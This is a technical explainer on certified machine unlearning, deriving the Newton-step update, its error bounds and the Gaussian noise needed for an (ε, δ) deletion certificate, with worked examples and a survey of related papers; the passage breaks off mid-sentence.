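# Certified machine unlearning with Hessian-based updates and calibrated noise: how the guarantee is derived and what it assumes

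## What a deletion certificate promises

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Certified machine unlearning comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, anyone who inspects the resulting model has only a limited ability to distinguish it from a model trained without those examples. One family of methods takes a single Newton step, a correction computed from the curvature of the training loss, towards the model that retraining would have produced. It then adds enough random noise to mask the remaining error.

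Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often take this to include models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the question is still open. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered one company to delete the models and algorithms it built from the data of users who had closed their accounts. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) reads that order as a hint that firms may have to retrain their models.

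### Training and retraining

To train a model is to choose parameters w that make an average loss small. Take n examples z_1, …, z_n and a loss f(w, z) that measures how badly the model with parameters w does on example z. The trained model w* minimises

F(w) = (1/n) · [f(w, z_1) + … + f(w, z_n)].

A deletion request names m of these examples, the deleted set. The other n − m form the retained set, and F_r is the average loss over the retained set. Minimising F_r from scratch gives the retrained model, w_r. The deleted examples had no part in producing w_r, so it is the natural ideal. However, Sekhari and colleagues estimate that training a modern model takes weeks of computation and resources worth millions, and a firm would have to repeat that training for every request.

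In one toy problem of theirs the ideal costs almost nothing. Let the model be a single number w and the loss (w − z)², so that the best w is the average of the data. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 that average is 4. Delete the 10, and a short formula turns the old average into the new one:

w_r = n/(n − m) · (w* − (sum of the deleted examples)/n) = (4/3) · (4 − 10/4) = 2.

Few models of practical interest have such a formula. Even the formula for the average needs the number of examples, which the trained model does not contain. The datasets (4, 0) and (4, 1, 1) both have average 2, but deleting the 4 should leave an average of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses such pairs of datasets to derive general lower bounds, which show that a procedure that receives only the trained model and the deleted examples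 cannot always match retraining. The Newton step gets the missing information from the curvature of the loss on the retained set.

### Slope, curvature and their limits

The proof that a Newton step lands near w_r depends on a few quantities from calculus, which a one-parameter model is enough to illustrate.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, with one entry per parameter. It is zero at a minimum. For the loss (w − 2)², the gradient is 2(w − 2), which equals 1 at w = 2.5. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and describes curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. It has d² entries for a model with d parameters, so in this one-parameter example it is a single number, 2 at every w.

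A loss is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if its curvature is at least μ everywhere and in every direction. If the slope at some point has size g, the minimum is then at most g/μ away. In the example, μ is 2 and the slope at 2.5 is 1, so the bound is 0.5, which is also the actual distance to the minimum. No such bound holds for a loss with flat stretches, because the slope can be tiny far from the minimum.

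A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function changes. The gradient bound L is the largest possible norm of the gradient of one example's loss, so it limits a single example's influence on the parameters. The Hessian Lipschitz constant M bounds how fast the curvature changes, so the Hessians at two points differ by at most M times the distance between them. For the loss (w − 2)², M is 0 because the curvature is constant, but the slope grows without limit, so L exists only if w stays within a bounded range.

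Logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no classification, has the opposite properties: its loss has a bounded slope but is not strongly convex. With one parameter and one positive example at 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). Its slope stays between −1 and 0, so L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant. Its curvature peaks at 1/4 and approaches zero as w moves away from 0 in either direction, so the loss becomes strongly convex only with an added penalty such as (μ/2)w². *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), which developed the Newton-step method for linear classifiers, uses 1/4 as the Lipschitz constant of this curvature. The curvature's maximum rate of change is about 0.096, so 1/4 is a safe bound but not a tight one.

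### Why a nearby model is not enough

An update that takes little compute may end within 0.001 of the retrained model and still reveal with certainty that the deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with linear regression, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their dataset has d examples. The input of example i is the i-th basis vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i, and its target is the number i. Only example i affects weight i, so training that starts from zero, or that penalises large weights, gives weight i a non-zero value if example i is in the data and exactly zero if it is not.

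If we delete example 3, retraining sets the third weight to 0, while an approximate procedure may leave it at 0.001. The two models make nearly the same predictions, but anyone who sees the non-zero third weight can tell that example 3 was in the training data.

Adding random noise to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01, makes the leftover 0.001 hard to detect. If the third weight was equally likely to have been 0.001 or 0 before the noise, an observer who sees only the noisy value can guess which it was correctly at most 52% of the time.

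Thudi, Jia and colleagues, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object to defining unlearning by closeness for a different reason. Different datasets can yield the same model, so parameters alone do not show which data produced them. Both arguments are reasons to compare procedures instead of individual models. Training is also usually random. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) note in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a different random seed changes the starting point and the order of the data, and therefore the final weights. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models.

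### What an observer may conclude

Two random outputs X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if the unlearned model and a reference model satisfy this relation for every dataset and every permitted deleted set. The set S can contain, for example, all models whose third weight exceeds 0.02, or all models that label a particular photograph a cat. The guarantee therefore holds against every test that anyone could run on the model.

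When ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, e^ε is about 2.72. If an observer's test for traces of the deleted example falsely flags 1% of reference models, it flags at most 2.73% of unlearned models. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags at most 13.6% of unlearned models.

The same numbers also limit how far inspecting the model can change someone's belief that it once contained the example. Leaving δ aside, someone who started at 10% can reach at most 23%, and someone who started at 50% can reach at most 73%. This cap is fairly loose; with ε = 0.1, the second person could reach only 52.5%. The δ allows outcomes that never occur under the reference to occur under unlearning with total probability up to one in 10,000, and any of them would prove that the example had been there. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) treats both readings at length,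 applies them to the 2020 US census, and shows that analysts can tailor such statements to the particular inference an attacker attempts.

The cap is weaker when an observer tries to infer which of two candidate sets somebody deleted, given the same retained data. Each of the two unlearned models is within ε of the same reference, so they are within 2ε of each other. At ε = 1, the factor rises from e^ε ≈ 2.7 to e^(2ε) ≈ 7.4. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses this 2ε step in its work on testing certificates.

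### Three reference models

The definition leaves open what the unlearned model should resemble, and researchers have given three answers.

Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the output of the original training algorithm on the retained set. This is the most literal choice, and retraining satisfies it trivially with ε = 0. But if training is deterministic, retraining always gives the same weights w_r, and a model with added noise is easy to tell apart from them. Training therefore has to be random too, so Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the training loss. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, even if no deletion request ever arrives.

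Sekhari and colleagues avoid that drawback by using as their reference the same unlearning procedure, run on the retrained model with nothing to delete. Training can stay deterministic because noise enters only at deletion. For a Newton step followed by noise, the reference is w_r plus noise of the same size, so the proof has to compare two distributions with the same spread and slightly different centres. This choice of reference slightly changes what the certificate means. It hides what the deletion removed, but an observer may notice from the noise that some deletion took place.

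*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the loosest definition. It requires only that there exist an algorithm, which nobody has to run, that takes the retained data alone as input and produces an output (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the unlearned model. The definition reduces to Guo's if that algorithm is ordinary training, and matches Sekhari's if it is retraining followed by an empty deletion.

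This freedom allows useless procedures, such as one that answers every request with the same untrained network, which passes with ε = 0. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, think it should pass because the network contains nothing about the deleted record, and they fault the retraining standard for excluding it. They would accept as a reference any random variable independent of that record. *Position* (2026) disagrees, allowing a choice of closeness measures but always using retraining on the retained set as the baseline. The untrained network also passes Sekhari's comparison, because its output is the same with or without a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues address this by adding an accuracy condition, counting how many examples a procedure can delete while its expected loss on fresh data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable.

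A certificate that saves real work over retraining has to use some fact about how training went, and the Newton method uses the fact that w* minimises F. An appendix to *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) shows why by considering an unlearning procedure whose certificate holds for every training algorithm. Any training algorithm can be altered to return an all-zero model whenever a certain point x is in the data and otherwise train as before. Deleting a set D from a properly trained model leaves the same retained set as deleting D and x from the all-zero model, so both deletions have the same reference and their results must be nearly indistinguishable. The procedure therefore does as well from zeros as from the trained model, which means that it is in effect retraining.

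### The relation to differential privacy

The definition is modeled on differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one example are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. A model trained this way satisfies the certificate after a single deletion without any update, because the datasets with and without the deleted example differ only in that example. Further deletions weaken the guarantee. When δ = 0, deleting m examples multiplies ε by m.

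Private training is thus sufficient for certified unlearning but not necessary. Guo and colleagues give the nearest-neighbour classifier as a counterexample. It stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Erasing an example produces exactly the classifier that would have existed without it, so ε = 0, and takes almost no computation. Yet the classifier is far from private, because it stores its training data verbatim. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) explain in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning has to hide the data that was removed but not the data that remains.

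The narrower task allows better results. For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues proved that private training can handle on the order of n/√d deletions before accuracy on new data suffers, where d is the number of parameters. An unlearning procedure that uses information about which examples it must delete can handle on the order of n/d^(1/4). With 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth.

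### Outside the certificate

This guarantee concerns a single model, released after the deletion. An observer who also kept the original model can learn much more about the deleted record. In the toy problem, the average of four numbers was 4 and the average of the remaining three was 2, so the deleted number was 4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10. Comparing the two averages exposed the record even though the unlearning was perfect. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, make the same point with sums and show that a nearest-neighbour classifier can also reveal a deleted example to someone who queries it before and after the deletion.

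Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) carried out the attack on linear regression in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. Multiplying the change in the parameters by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives a multiple of the deleted example's input vector. The attacker estimates the covariance matrix from public data of the same kind and determines the scale from a feature that equals 1 in every record. The researchers fully retrained the models after deletion, so imperfect unlearning cannot explain the leak.

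Language models have the same weakness. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on a benchmark dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. They gave an attacker the first half of each deleted passage. The attacker recovered the exact second half 0.4% of the time using only the retrained model, 10.1% using only the original model, and 22.4% using both. On the larger Llama2-7b, adding the retrained model helped less, raising the rate from 38.4% to 43.8%.

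Chourasia and Shah set such attacks aside because, they argue, the right to erasure does not cover information published before the request. That may be a correct reading of the law, but it is little help to the person concerned when the model's weights are public and other people have old copies.

Chourasia and Shah are more worried about deletion requests that depend on the published model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) had already observed that earlier guarantees cover only requests chosen without regard to that model, and Chourasia and Shah show how even exact retraining can leak deleted data when requests do depend on it. Suppose the model is the sum of three people's numbers, which are −2, 2 and an unknown number that is either −1 or 1. People with negative numbers ask for deletion if the published sum is negative, and people with positive numbers ask if it is positive. If the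 unknown number is −1, the sum is −1, both negative numbers are deleted, and retraining gives 2. If it is 1, the sum is 1, both positive numbers are deleted, and retraining gives −2. The retrained model therefore reveals the unknown number, even though that number is no longer in the data.

The certificate covers only the examples on the deletion list. If a second copy of a deleted photograph remains in the retained set, the reference model learned from that copy, and the unlearned model may reproduce whatever the reference would. The certificate also doesn't cover copies in backups or on other companies' servers. Even if no copies remain, a retrained model may classify a deleted example correctly because it learned from similar ones. For this reason, Triantafillou and colleagues would call the task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of an entire concept or behaviour. For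 example, Bogen and colleagues note that a company could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman from its training data, and its image generator might still draw something that looks like him.

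## The Newton update and how far it lands from the retrained model

At the trained model w*, the gradient of the full loss F is zero, but the gradient of the retained loss F_r usually is not. The gradient of F_r is zero at the retrained model w_r, which is unknown without retraining. The Newton update estimates w_r from the gradient and Hessian of F_r at w*.

### Deriving the update

Write ∇F_r(w) for the gradient of the retained loss at w, and H for the Hessian of F_r at w*. Close to w*, the gradient changes almost linearly, and H is its rate of change:

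∇F_r(w) ≈ ∇F_r(w*) + H(w − w*).

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain the update by setting w = w_r in this expansion. The left-hand side is then zero, because w_r minimises F_r. Solving for w_r gives only an estimate of it, since the expansion is approximate. That estimate is the updated model:

w̃ = w* − H⁻¹∇F_r(w*).

With one parameter, the step length is the slope divided by the curvature. With many parameters, multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ does the same division in every direction. A given slope therefore produces a longer step where the loss curves less.

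Computing ∇F_r(w*) seems to require a pass over all the retained data, but the fact that w* minimises F makes this unnecessary. The gradients of all n examples add up to zero at w*, so the retained examples' gradients add up to minus the sum of the deleted examples' gradients. Dividing by the number of retained examples gives

∇F_r(w*) = −(1/(n − m)) · (sum of ∇f(w*, z) over the deleted set).

As Zhang and colleagues point out, this reduces the work from one gradient per retained example to one per deleted example. It is valid only if training really reached the minimum. If training stopped early, the n gradients add up to something other than zero, and the shortcut ignores the difference. Substituting the rescaled gradient into the update gives the form that most unlearning procedures use:

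w̃ = w* + (1/(n − m)) · H⁻¹ · (sum of ∇f(w*, z) over the deleted set).

In the toy problem with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the trained model is 4. Deleting 10 removes a loss whose slope at 4 is 2(4 − 10) = −12, and the average retained loss has curvature 2. The step is therefore −12/(3 · 2) = −2, which moves the model from 4 to 2, exactly the retrained model.

The formula also gives different steps for the datasets (4, 0) and (4, 1, 1), although both have average 2 and the example 4 has slope −4 at that point in both. Multiplying H by n − m gives the total curvature of the retained examples, which is 2 in the first dataset and 4 in the second. The steps are therefore −2 and −1, which lead to the correct averages of the retained examples, 0 and 1.

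### The difference from an influence function

Both Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues call this step an influence function. The classical influence function, a tool from regression statistics, is slightly different. It is the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the weight of one example in the training loss. Extending that derivative all the way to removal gives the step

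(1/n) · H_full⁻¹ · (sum of ∇f(w*, z) over the deleted set),

where H_full is the Hessian of F at w*, computed on all the data. The Newton update divides the deleted gradients by the total curvature of the retained examples. The influence function divides them by the total curvature of all the examples, including the deleted ones. With one parameter and a convex loss, its step is therefore too short whenever the deleted examples have any curvature. In the example with four numbers, it is −12/(4 · 2) = −1.5, which leads to 2.5 instead of 2.

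The discrepancy can be much larger if a deleted example supplied most of the curvature in some direction. In the earlier linear regression, only example i affects weight i. With ten examples and a penalty of 0.05‖w‖² added to each example's loss, training sets the third weight to 2, and retraining without example 3 would set it to 0. Deleting the example reduces the loss's curvature in the direction of that weight from 0.3 to 0.1. The Newton update moves the weight from 2 to exactly 0, while the influence function moves it only to 1.4.

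The influence function's practical advantage is that a company can invert H_full once, before any request arrives, and reuse the result for every later deletion. For a fixed number of deleted examples, its additional error shrinks as 1/n², like the Newton update's error. But this additional error depends on the curvature of the deleted examples, so it remains even when the loss is exactly quadratic. The error bounds below apply only to a step that uses the retained-set Hessian.

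### What the update costs

Each example contributes a d × d matrix to the Hessian H of a model with d parameters. Forming H from n examples therefore takes on the order of nd² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. Guo and colleagues suggest forming H during training, so that mainly the inversion remains when a removal request arrives.

Sekhari and colleagues use this idea to avoid keeping the training data. Their training algorithm stores the full-data Hessian at w*. The unlearning algorithm then computes the Hessians of the m deleted examples, subtracts them from the stored total and inverts the result. This takes on the order of md² + d³ operations, regardless of the size of the retained set, and requires storing d² numbers.

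For small models, removing a data point with a Newton update is much faster than retraining. Guo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST dataset, whose images have 784 pixels, so the Hessian has about 615,000 entries. Training took 15.6 seconds and a removal took 0.04 seconds. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries and fill four terabytes at four bytes each, so deep-learning researchers approximate the effect of H⁻¹ instead of computing it.

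### The error bound, line by line

The update would be exact if the Hessian were constant between w* and w_r. Its error comes from the change in the Hessian between those points, which the Hessian Lipschitz constant M limits. The following proof is essentially the one Zhang and colleagues give. Let e = w* − w_r, and let H(w) be the Hessian of F_r at w, with H short for H(w*).

Subtracting w_r from both sides of the update gives

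w̃ − w_r = e − H⁻¹∇F_r(w*).

The gradient of F_r is zero at w_r. Its value at w* is therefore the total change in the gradient along the straight line between the two models. The Hessian is the rate of that change, so adding it up along the line gives the integral form of Taylor's theorem:

∇F_r(w*) = ∫₀¹ H(w* − te) e dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point w* − te moves from w* to w_r. This line is an exact equality. Next, write e as H⁻¹He, which changes nothing, and put the two lines together:

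w̃ − w_r = H⁻¹ ∫₀¹ [H − H(w* − te)] e dt.

The bracket contains the difference between the Hessian at w*, which the update uses, and the Hessian at a point further along the line. These two points are t‖e‖ apart, so by the definition of M the bracket has norm at most Mt‖e‖. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which gives the first error bound:

‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ (M/2) · ‖H⁻¹‖ · ‖w* − w_r‖².

Here ‖H⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which H⁻¹ can lengthen a vector. For a strongly convex loss, it equals 1 divided by the smallest curvature at w*. The proof requires only an invertible H, a zero gradient at w_r and a value of M that is valid along the line. It does not require convexity, so Zhang and colleagues could use it as their starting point for neural networks.

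If M = 0, the right-hand side is zero and the update gives exactly w_r. Least-squares regression meets this condition, with or without a squared penalty on the weights, because its loss is quadratic. Guo and colleagues note that the update then achieves ε = 0 without any noise. Heinzler and colleagues left squared loss out of their accuracy tests of the Newton method for the same reason.

### From the first bound to a usable one

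The first bound contains the distance from w* to w_r, which is unknown. Strong convexity and the gradient bound L make it possible to replace that distance with known quantities. Each deleted example's gradient has norm at most L, so the rescaled gradient derived above satisfies

‖∇F_r(w*)‖ ≤ mL/(n − m).

With strong convexity constant μ, the minimum of F_r is at most the size of this slope divided by μ away:

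‖w* − w_r‖ ≤ mL/(μ(n − m)).

Strong convexity also ensures that ‖H⁻¹‖ is at most 1/μ. Inserting both into the first bound gives

‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ M m² L² / (2μ³(n − m)²).

Heinzler and colleagues prove the same bound, but their formula has n² in the denominator because they use n for the number of retained examples. An unlearning procedure can use any proven upper bound of this kind as the error bound Δ from which it computes its noise.

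The bound is proportional to M/μ³, with one factor of 1/μ coming from the inverse Hessian and two from the squared distance. An M that is ten times too small therefore makes the bound ten times too small, and halving μ makes it eight times larger.

The corresponding lemma of Sekhari and colleagues has a different constant. They assume that every example's loss is strongly convex with constant μ, has gradients of norm at most L and has a Hessian with Lipschitz constant M. They then prove

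‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ 2M m² L² / (μ³n²).

The two results differ only in how they estimate the distance between w* and w_r. If we put 2mL/(μn) in place of that distance in the first bound, together with 1/μ for ‖H⁻¹‖, we get exactly the constant of Sekhari and colleagues:

(M/(2μ)) · (2mL/(μn))² = 2M m² L² / (μ³n²).

This distance estimate is twice as large as it needs to be. The full loss F has a slope of at most mL/n at w_r, because only the deleted examples contribute to it there. Under the assumptions of Sekhari and colleagues, F is also strongly convex, so w* and w_r are at most mL/(μn) apart. Squaring this smaller distance gives a quarter of their bound.

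The bound with (n − m)² is also smaller than their bound when m is less than half of n. For a single deletion from a large dataset, the difference is a factor of almost four. Both bounds are correct, but the larger one leads to more noise than the proof requires.

### One step compared with none

Without the Newton update, the noise added to w* would have to cover a distance of up to mL/(μ(n − m)), a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows. After the update, the bound on the remaining distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n².

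This faster rate let Sekhari and colleagues raise the number of possible deletions, m, from the order of n/√d to n/d^(1/4). Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d, which has to stay small to preserve accuracy. Because σ is proportional to m/n without an update and to m²/n² after a Newton update, the update reduces this length from the order of √d · m/n to √d · m²/n².

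The gain depends on m being small compared with n. If a company always deletes 1% of its data, m/(n − m) stays at 1/99, and neither bound improves as the dataset grows.

The update may also make matters worse if w* is too far from w_r. The first bound guarantees an improvement only if

‖w* − w_r‖ < 2/(M‖H⁻¹‖).

Beyond that distance, the curvature at w* may be a poor estimate of the curvature near the minimum. Take a retained loss of w²/2 + w³/6, which has a minimum at 0 and curvature 1 + w. At w = −0.9 the slope is −0.495 and the curvature is only 0.1, so the Newton update moves the model by +4.95, to 4.05, more than four times as far from the minimum as it started. Here M is 1 and ‖H⁻¹‖ is 10, so the bound guarantees an improvement only for distances below 0.2.

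### An example in one dimension

The same loss shows how tight the bounds are when the update works well. Restrict w to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and give an example with value z the loss

f(w, z) = w²/2 + w³/6 − zw.

Its slope is w + w²/2 − z, and its curvature is 1 + w for every z, so M = 1. Within the permitted range, the curvature is smallest at w = −0.5, which gives μ = 0.5.

Now let 99 retained examples have z = 0 and one deleted example have z = 10.5. The steepest slope for any of these examples in the range is −10.875, for the deleted example at w = −0.5, so L = 10.875.

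The average of all 100 values of z is 0.105. The trained model therefore solves w + w²/2 = 0.105, which gives w* = 0.1. Without the deleted example the equation is w + w²/2 = 0, and w_r = 0. Both minima are inside the permitted range, so the gradient really is zero at each of them. At w* the retained loss has slope 0.105 and curvature 1.1, and the update gives

w̃ = 0.1 − 0.105/1.1 ≈ 0.00455.

One Newton step has removed more than 95% of the distance to the retrained model, leaving 0.00455, compared with 0.0055 for the influence function. The privacy level then depends on how large the noise is relative to the 0.00455 that remains.

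The first error bound is (1/2) · (1/1.1) · 0.1² ≈ 0.00455, which exactly equals the actual error. The two agree because the curvature changes at the maximum rate M along the whole line from w* to w_r. The factor M/2 in the first bound therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions.

The worst-case bounds are much looser. The version with (n − m)² gives about 0.048, roughly 11 times the actual error, and the lemma of Sekhari and colleagues gives about 0.19, roughly 42 times. Most of the excess in the first bound comes from μ. The formula uses μ = 0.5, the curvature at an end of the range that neither model comes near, but the curvature between the two models is never below 1. With μ = 1, the bound would be 0.006.

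Adding more retained examples with z = 0 shows the two rates:

| Total examples n | Distance without an update | Distance after the update | Bound with (n − m)² | Bound of Sekhari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00455 | 0.048 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.0104 | 0.000054 | 0.00047 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.00105 | 0.00000055 | 0.0000047 | 0.000019 |

### Bounding the gradient instead of the distance

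Guo and colleagues instead bound the gradient residual, which is the gradient of the retained loss at the updated model. When the loss is strongly convex, the residual is zero only at w_r. Bounding it suits their method because the random linear term in their training loss shifts the gradient by a constant vector.

They sum losses instead of averaging them, and their models are linear classifiers. Each example has a prediction loss ℓ and a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², so the penalty strength λ takes the place of μ. Inputs have norm at most 1, and C bounds the gradient of the prediction loss. The second derivative of ℓ with respect to the model's score has Lipschitz constant γ, which takes the place of M. For one deleted example, their theorem limits the norm of the gradient residual of the summed loss to

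4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

The proof first bounds the length of the Newton step. Deleting an example removes its prediction loss, whose gradient has norm at most C, and its share of the penalty, whose gradient has norm λ‖w*‖. This second norm is also at most C because the prediction-loss and penalty gradients cancel at the minimum, so the deleted gradient has norm at most 2C. The summed retained loss has curvature at least λ(n − 1), so the step has length at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Over that step, the summed Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the step's length. Multiplying this change by the length gives the theorem's bound. If m examples are deleted together, the bound is multiplied by m², and n − m replaces n − 1.

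One line of this proof is wrong as written. It assumes that the Hessian at a single point on the line from w* to w̃, multiplied by the step, gives the entire change in the gradient. This mean-value equality holds for functions with a single output, but a gradient has d components, and each may need a different point.

A convex loss with two parameters is enough to show the problem:

w₁²/2 + w₁³/6 + w₂²/2 + w₂⁴/12.

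Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first component of the gradient changes by 3/2 and the second by 4/3. The curvature in the first direction is 1 + w₁, which equals 3/2 halfway along the line. The curvature in the second is 1 + w₂², which equals 4/3 about 58% of the way along, so no single point on the line has curvatures that match both changes.

The integral form of Taylor's theorem repairs the proof, because it averages the Hessian over the whole line and needs no special point. For the average loss, and with s = w̃ − w* for the step, the gradient residual is

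∇F_r(w̃) = ∫₀¹ [H(w* + ts) − H] s dt,

and its norm is at most (M/2)‖s‖². The original proof allowed for the largest possible change in the Hessian, M‖s‖, while the average along the line is at most half of that. The theorem is therefore true, and its constant can be 2 instead of 4.

The residual bound also implies a bound on the distance to w_r. Dividing by n − 1 converts the summed loss to the average loss, and dividing by λ converts a slope into a distance. With the improved constant, the result is

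‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ 2γC² / (λ³(n − 1)²).

This is the same as the earlier worst-case bound with m = 1, M = γ, μ = λ and L = 2C.

For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With λ = 0.01 and 10,001 examples, their original constant bounds the distance at 0.01 after one deletion. The integral form lowers this bound to 0.005, and replacing 1/4 with the true maximum rate of change, about 0.096, lowers it further to about 0.0019. Without any update, the bound is 0.02.

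With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.001, the bound on the distance without an update rises tenfold, to 0.2. The bound after the update rises a thousandfold, to about 1.9, even with the sharper constants. The update may still land close to w_r in that case, but the worst-case bound no longer guarantees it.

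## How the error bound sets the amount of noise

The updated model w̃ lies within the error bound Δ of the retrained model w_r, and random noise has to hide the remaining distance. As Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) note in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Newton-step methods add this noise in one of two places. Sekhari and colleagues add it to the parameters after the update, while Guo and colleagues add a random term to the training loss, before any deletion request.

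### Noise on the released parameters

Suppose a company releases w̃ + ν, where each entry of ν is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The reference is w_r + ν, and the distance D between w̃ and w_r is at most Δ.

An observer who sees a released model y can ask how much more likely it is under unlearning than under the reference. The logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss. A Gaussian density depends only on the distance to its centre, so

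privacy loss at y = (‖y − w_r‖² − ‖y − w̃‖²) / (2σ²).

Only the position of y along the line through w̃ and w_r affects this difference. If y came from unlearning, its position on that line is w̃ plus σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference of squares is then (D + σZ)² − (σZ)², which gives

privacy loss = D²/(2σ²) + (D/σ) · Z.

Let B be the set of models at which the privacy loss exceeds ε. Outside B, the density under unlearning is at most e^ε times the density under the reference. For every set S of models, therefore,

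Pr[w̃ + ν ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[w_r + ν ∈ S] + Pr[w̃ + ν ∈ B].

This is the certificate if the last term is at most δ. The reverse inequality follows by swapping the two centres.

The privacy loss exceeds ε when Z is greater than εσ/D − D/(2σ). This threshold is lowest when D = Δ, so it is enough to check that case. The classical formula for the noise is

σ = (Δ/ε) · c, with c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

and it turns the threshold into t = c − ε/(2c). A standard bound on the tail of the bell curve is Pr[Z > t] ≤ e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Since t² is at least c² − ε, and e^(−c²/2) equals δ/1.25,

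Pr[w̃ + ν ∈ B] ≤ δ · e^(ε/2) / (1.25 · √(2π) · t).

For ε up to 1, the factor multiplying δ is at most 0.53/t. For any δ below 0.7, t is larger than 0.53, so the factor is less than 1 and the proof is complete.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is 4.34, so the noise needs a standard deviation of 4.34Δ. In the one-dimensional example with 100 training examples, the worst-case bound was about 0.048, which gives σ ≈ 0.21. That is twice the distance of 0.1 between the original and retrained models. The updated model was actually only 0.00455 from the retrained one, so this much noise achieves an ε of about 0.05, but proving that would take a tighter bound. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls to 0.0000047 and σ to 0.00002, which is about 2% of the distance between the original and retrained models.

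The proof requires the same σ in both distributions. In Sekhari and colleagues' formula, σ grows with m², so m must be a fixed maximum request size. If m were the number of examples in the actual request, an empty request would get no noise, and anyone could distinguish the reference model from an unlearned one. Heinzler and colleagues point out that σ may still depend on the retained set, because that set is the same in both cases.

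### The exact condition

The classical formula is proven only for ε below 1, and the argument above extends the proof to ε = 1. As ε grows, the factor e^(ε/2) increases and the threshold t falls, so the bound on Pr[w̃ + ν ∈ B] eventually exceeds δ. With δ = 0.0001, the formula still holds at ε = 5 but fails at ε = 10, where its noise achieves only δ ≈ 0.00027.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that no formula of this type can work for every ε. For large ε and any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than 1/ε. They also give the exact condition. Gaussian noise achieves the certificate for all pairs of centres up to Δ apart if and only if

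Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This holds for every ε ≥ 0.

The first term is the probability of B under unlearning, and the second is e^ε times its probability under the reference. No other set S gives a larger difference between the two terms, because B contains exactly the models whose density under unlearning is more than e^ε times their density under the reference. The classical proof drops the second term and requires the first alone to stay below δ. This is stricter than necessary because the reference can also produce models in B.

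The condition has no closed solution for σ, but a computer can find the smallest valid value by binary search. For δ = 0.0001 the results are:

| ε | σ from the classical formula | Smallest valid σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.4Δ | 24.5Δ |
| 1 | 4.34Δ | 3.19Δ |
| 10 | 0.434Δ (too small) | 0.455Δ |

At ε = 1, the exact condition gives the same certificate with 46% less noise variance. Sekhari and colleagues use the classical formula and assume ε ≤ 1 throughout, so their certificate is valid, but they add more noise than it requires.

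### What the noise costs with many parameters

Neither formula for σ includes the number of parameters d, because the observer learns nothing from directions perpendicular to the line between the two centres. But that line depends on the deleted examples, so noise has to be added in every direction, which makes its typical length σ√d. With σ = 0.01, the noise moves a model with 100 parameters by about 0.1 and a model with a million parameters by about 10.

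Moving the parameters by σ√d raises the loss by at most Lσ√d, where L is the gradient bound. Sekhari and colleagues insert their σ and bound how far the expected loss on fresh data can exceed the best achievable. Up to constant factors, the bound is

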